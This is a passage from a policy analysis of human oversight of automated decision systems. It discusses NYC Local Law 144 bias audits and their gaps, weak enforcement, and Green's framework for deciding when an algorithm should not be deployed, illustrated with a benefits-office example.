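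This rule can seem to conflict with data protection guidance. If caseworkers almost never override the system, a regulator may suspect that it decides alone. If they override it often, the system looks unfit for use. An assessor can resolve this by measuring the system's error rate before anyone reviews its outputs, and testing the caseworkers separately with planted errors. At 1,000 claims a day, a system that got two wrong would need only two overrides, and the planted errors would show whether staff were still paying attention. The EDPS checklist does not cover the system's error rate, so an office could tick every box without finding out whether the warning applied to it.

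Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". The EDPS quotes their warning that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds", for example when a slow reviewer holds up a fast system and makes its decisions less consistent. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human-in-the-loop system as a whole, because human-machine systems are "more than the sum of their parts".

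This means an assessor cannot predict the result from a caseworker's skill or a system's accuracy alone. The same caseworker may do well when the screen shows the income records first and badly when it shows the recommendation first. A good grade therefore applies only to the combination of people, system and working conditions that was assessed.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits do not assess human oversight, but whether the law applies depends partly on how much discretion the employer says people have. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other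 conclusions, including those reached by people.

Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties, depending on how much weight they say they give its output. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used a tool of the kind the law covers, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have kept an unfavourable audit private. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, and the title refers to this uncertainty.

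An assessor can test how much a score influences decisions instead of relying on the employer's account. The benefits office could give its caseworkers 200 invented files, with a random half marked "grant" and the rest marked "refuse" as the recommendation. If they granted 90 of the 100 claims marked "grant" and only 20 of the 100 marked "refuse", the recommendation would clearly have a large influence on their decisions, regardless of the office's policy on discretion.

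The published audits also had serious gaps. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The main measure was the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and 53% of the audits contained at least one such ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool after a bad result.

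Some of the audits gave false assurance. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and some audits used randomly generated scores. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when this information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect.

An audit of a tool can also miss discrimination that its human overseers introduce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. If a tool recommends 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio is 1. If managers then reject 20 of the recommended women and five of the recommended men, 30 women and 45 men remain, and the ratio falls to 0.67. An audit of the tool alone would still find a ratio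 of 1.

Enforcement was weak too. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller's audit of December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17. These figures are second-hand, but a gap that large would mean the city's reviews had themselves given false assurance.

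*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. It was published by a consulting firm that conducts these bias audits. Oversight relies on self-reporting by public agencies as well as private employers. A later state audit found that the city relied on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

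The law has made some information about hiring tools public, but there is little sign that it has made hiring fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that employers' discretion makes it impossible for researchers to know whether discrimination has risen or fallen. Even the yearly duty to audit had a mixed effect, since Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. This is good evidence against a duty that lets employers decide whether it applies to them and sets no pass mark. It is much weaker evidence of what a duty with a clear scope, a minimum standard and regular inspections would achieve.

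### What a "do not deploy" result requires

Many oversight frameworks end in a list of gaps or a level, and an office can have a low level and keep its system running. To be able to reject a system, a framework has to begin with the decision itself. Green would first ban uses that violate fundamental rights, then ask how much individual discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

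| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness of the algorithm | Green's default |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |
| High | Low | People decide alone |
| Low | High | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides |
| High | High | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

In three of the four cases, the default is not to use the algorithm. Checking income against a fixed limit might belong in the third row, and deciding on a hardship payment in the second or fourth. If people and an algorithm will work together, Green asks for experiments before adoption, first with members of the public and then with practitioners.

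A framework that can return "do not deploy" would therefore need:

- an independent decision on whether the framework applies, so that managers cannot exempt a system by describing their staff as the real decision-makers
- a judgement on whether the use is acceptable, before anyone measures oversight
- a trial of the people and the system together, under realistic conditions
- a limit on harm that the organisation sets before it sees the results
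- a rule that missing or inconclusive evidence does not count as a pass
- someone outside the project with the power to refuse.

Green gives the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must report on the proposed uses and impacts of a surveillance technology. The city council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal.

In the benefits office, the 20 caseworkers could spend two days deciding 2,000 past claims with the system's help, after specialists had established the right answers. If they got 36 claims wrong, the error rate would be 18 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to just under 25, so the office would meet the board's limit. If they got 44 wrong, the rate would be 22, which is still below the limit, but the interval would extend to 29. The result would then be "do not deploy", at least until a larger trial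 had settled the matter.

Such a strict rule can delay a system that would reduce errors. If caseworkers make 80 wrong decisions a day without the system and would make 22 with it, each day of delay means 58 more wrong decisions. At the same error rate, the office would have to test about 11,000 claims to bring the whole interval below 25, which would occupy all its caseworkers for 11 days. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm without leaving things as they are, and the office could train its staff or simplify its forms, though these measures also take time.

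A framework could therefore permit temporary use on some of the claims where people and the system together clearly did better in the trial than current practice. That permission should end on a fixed date unless the office produces the missing evidence. Otherwise claimants would have to prove that the system was harming them before anyone switched it off.
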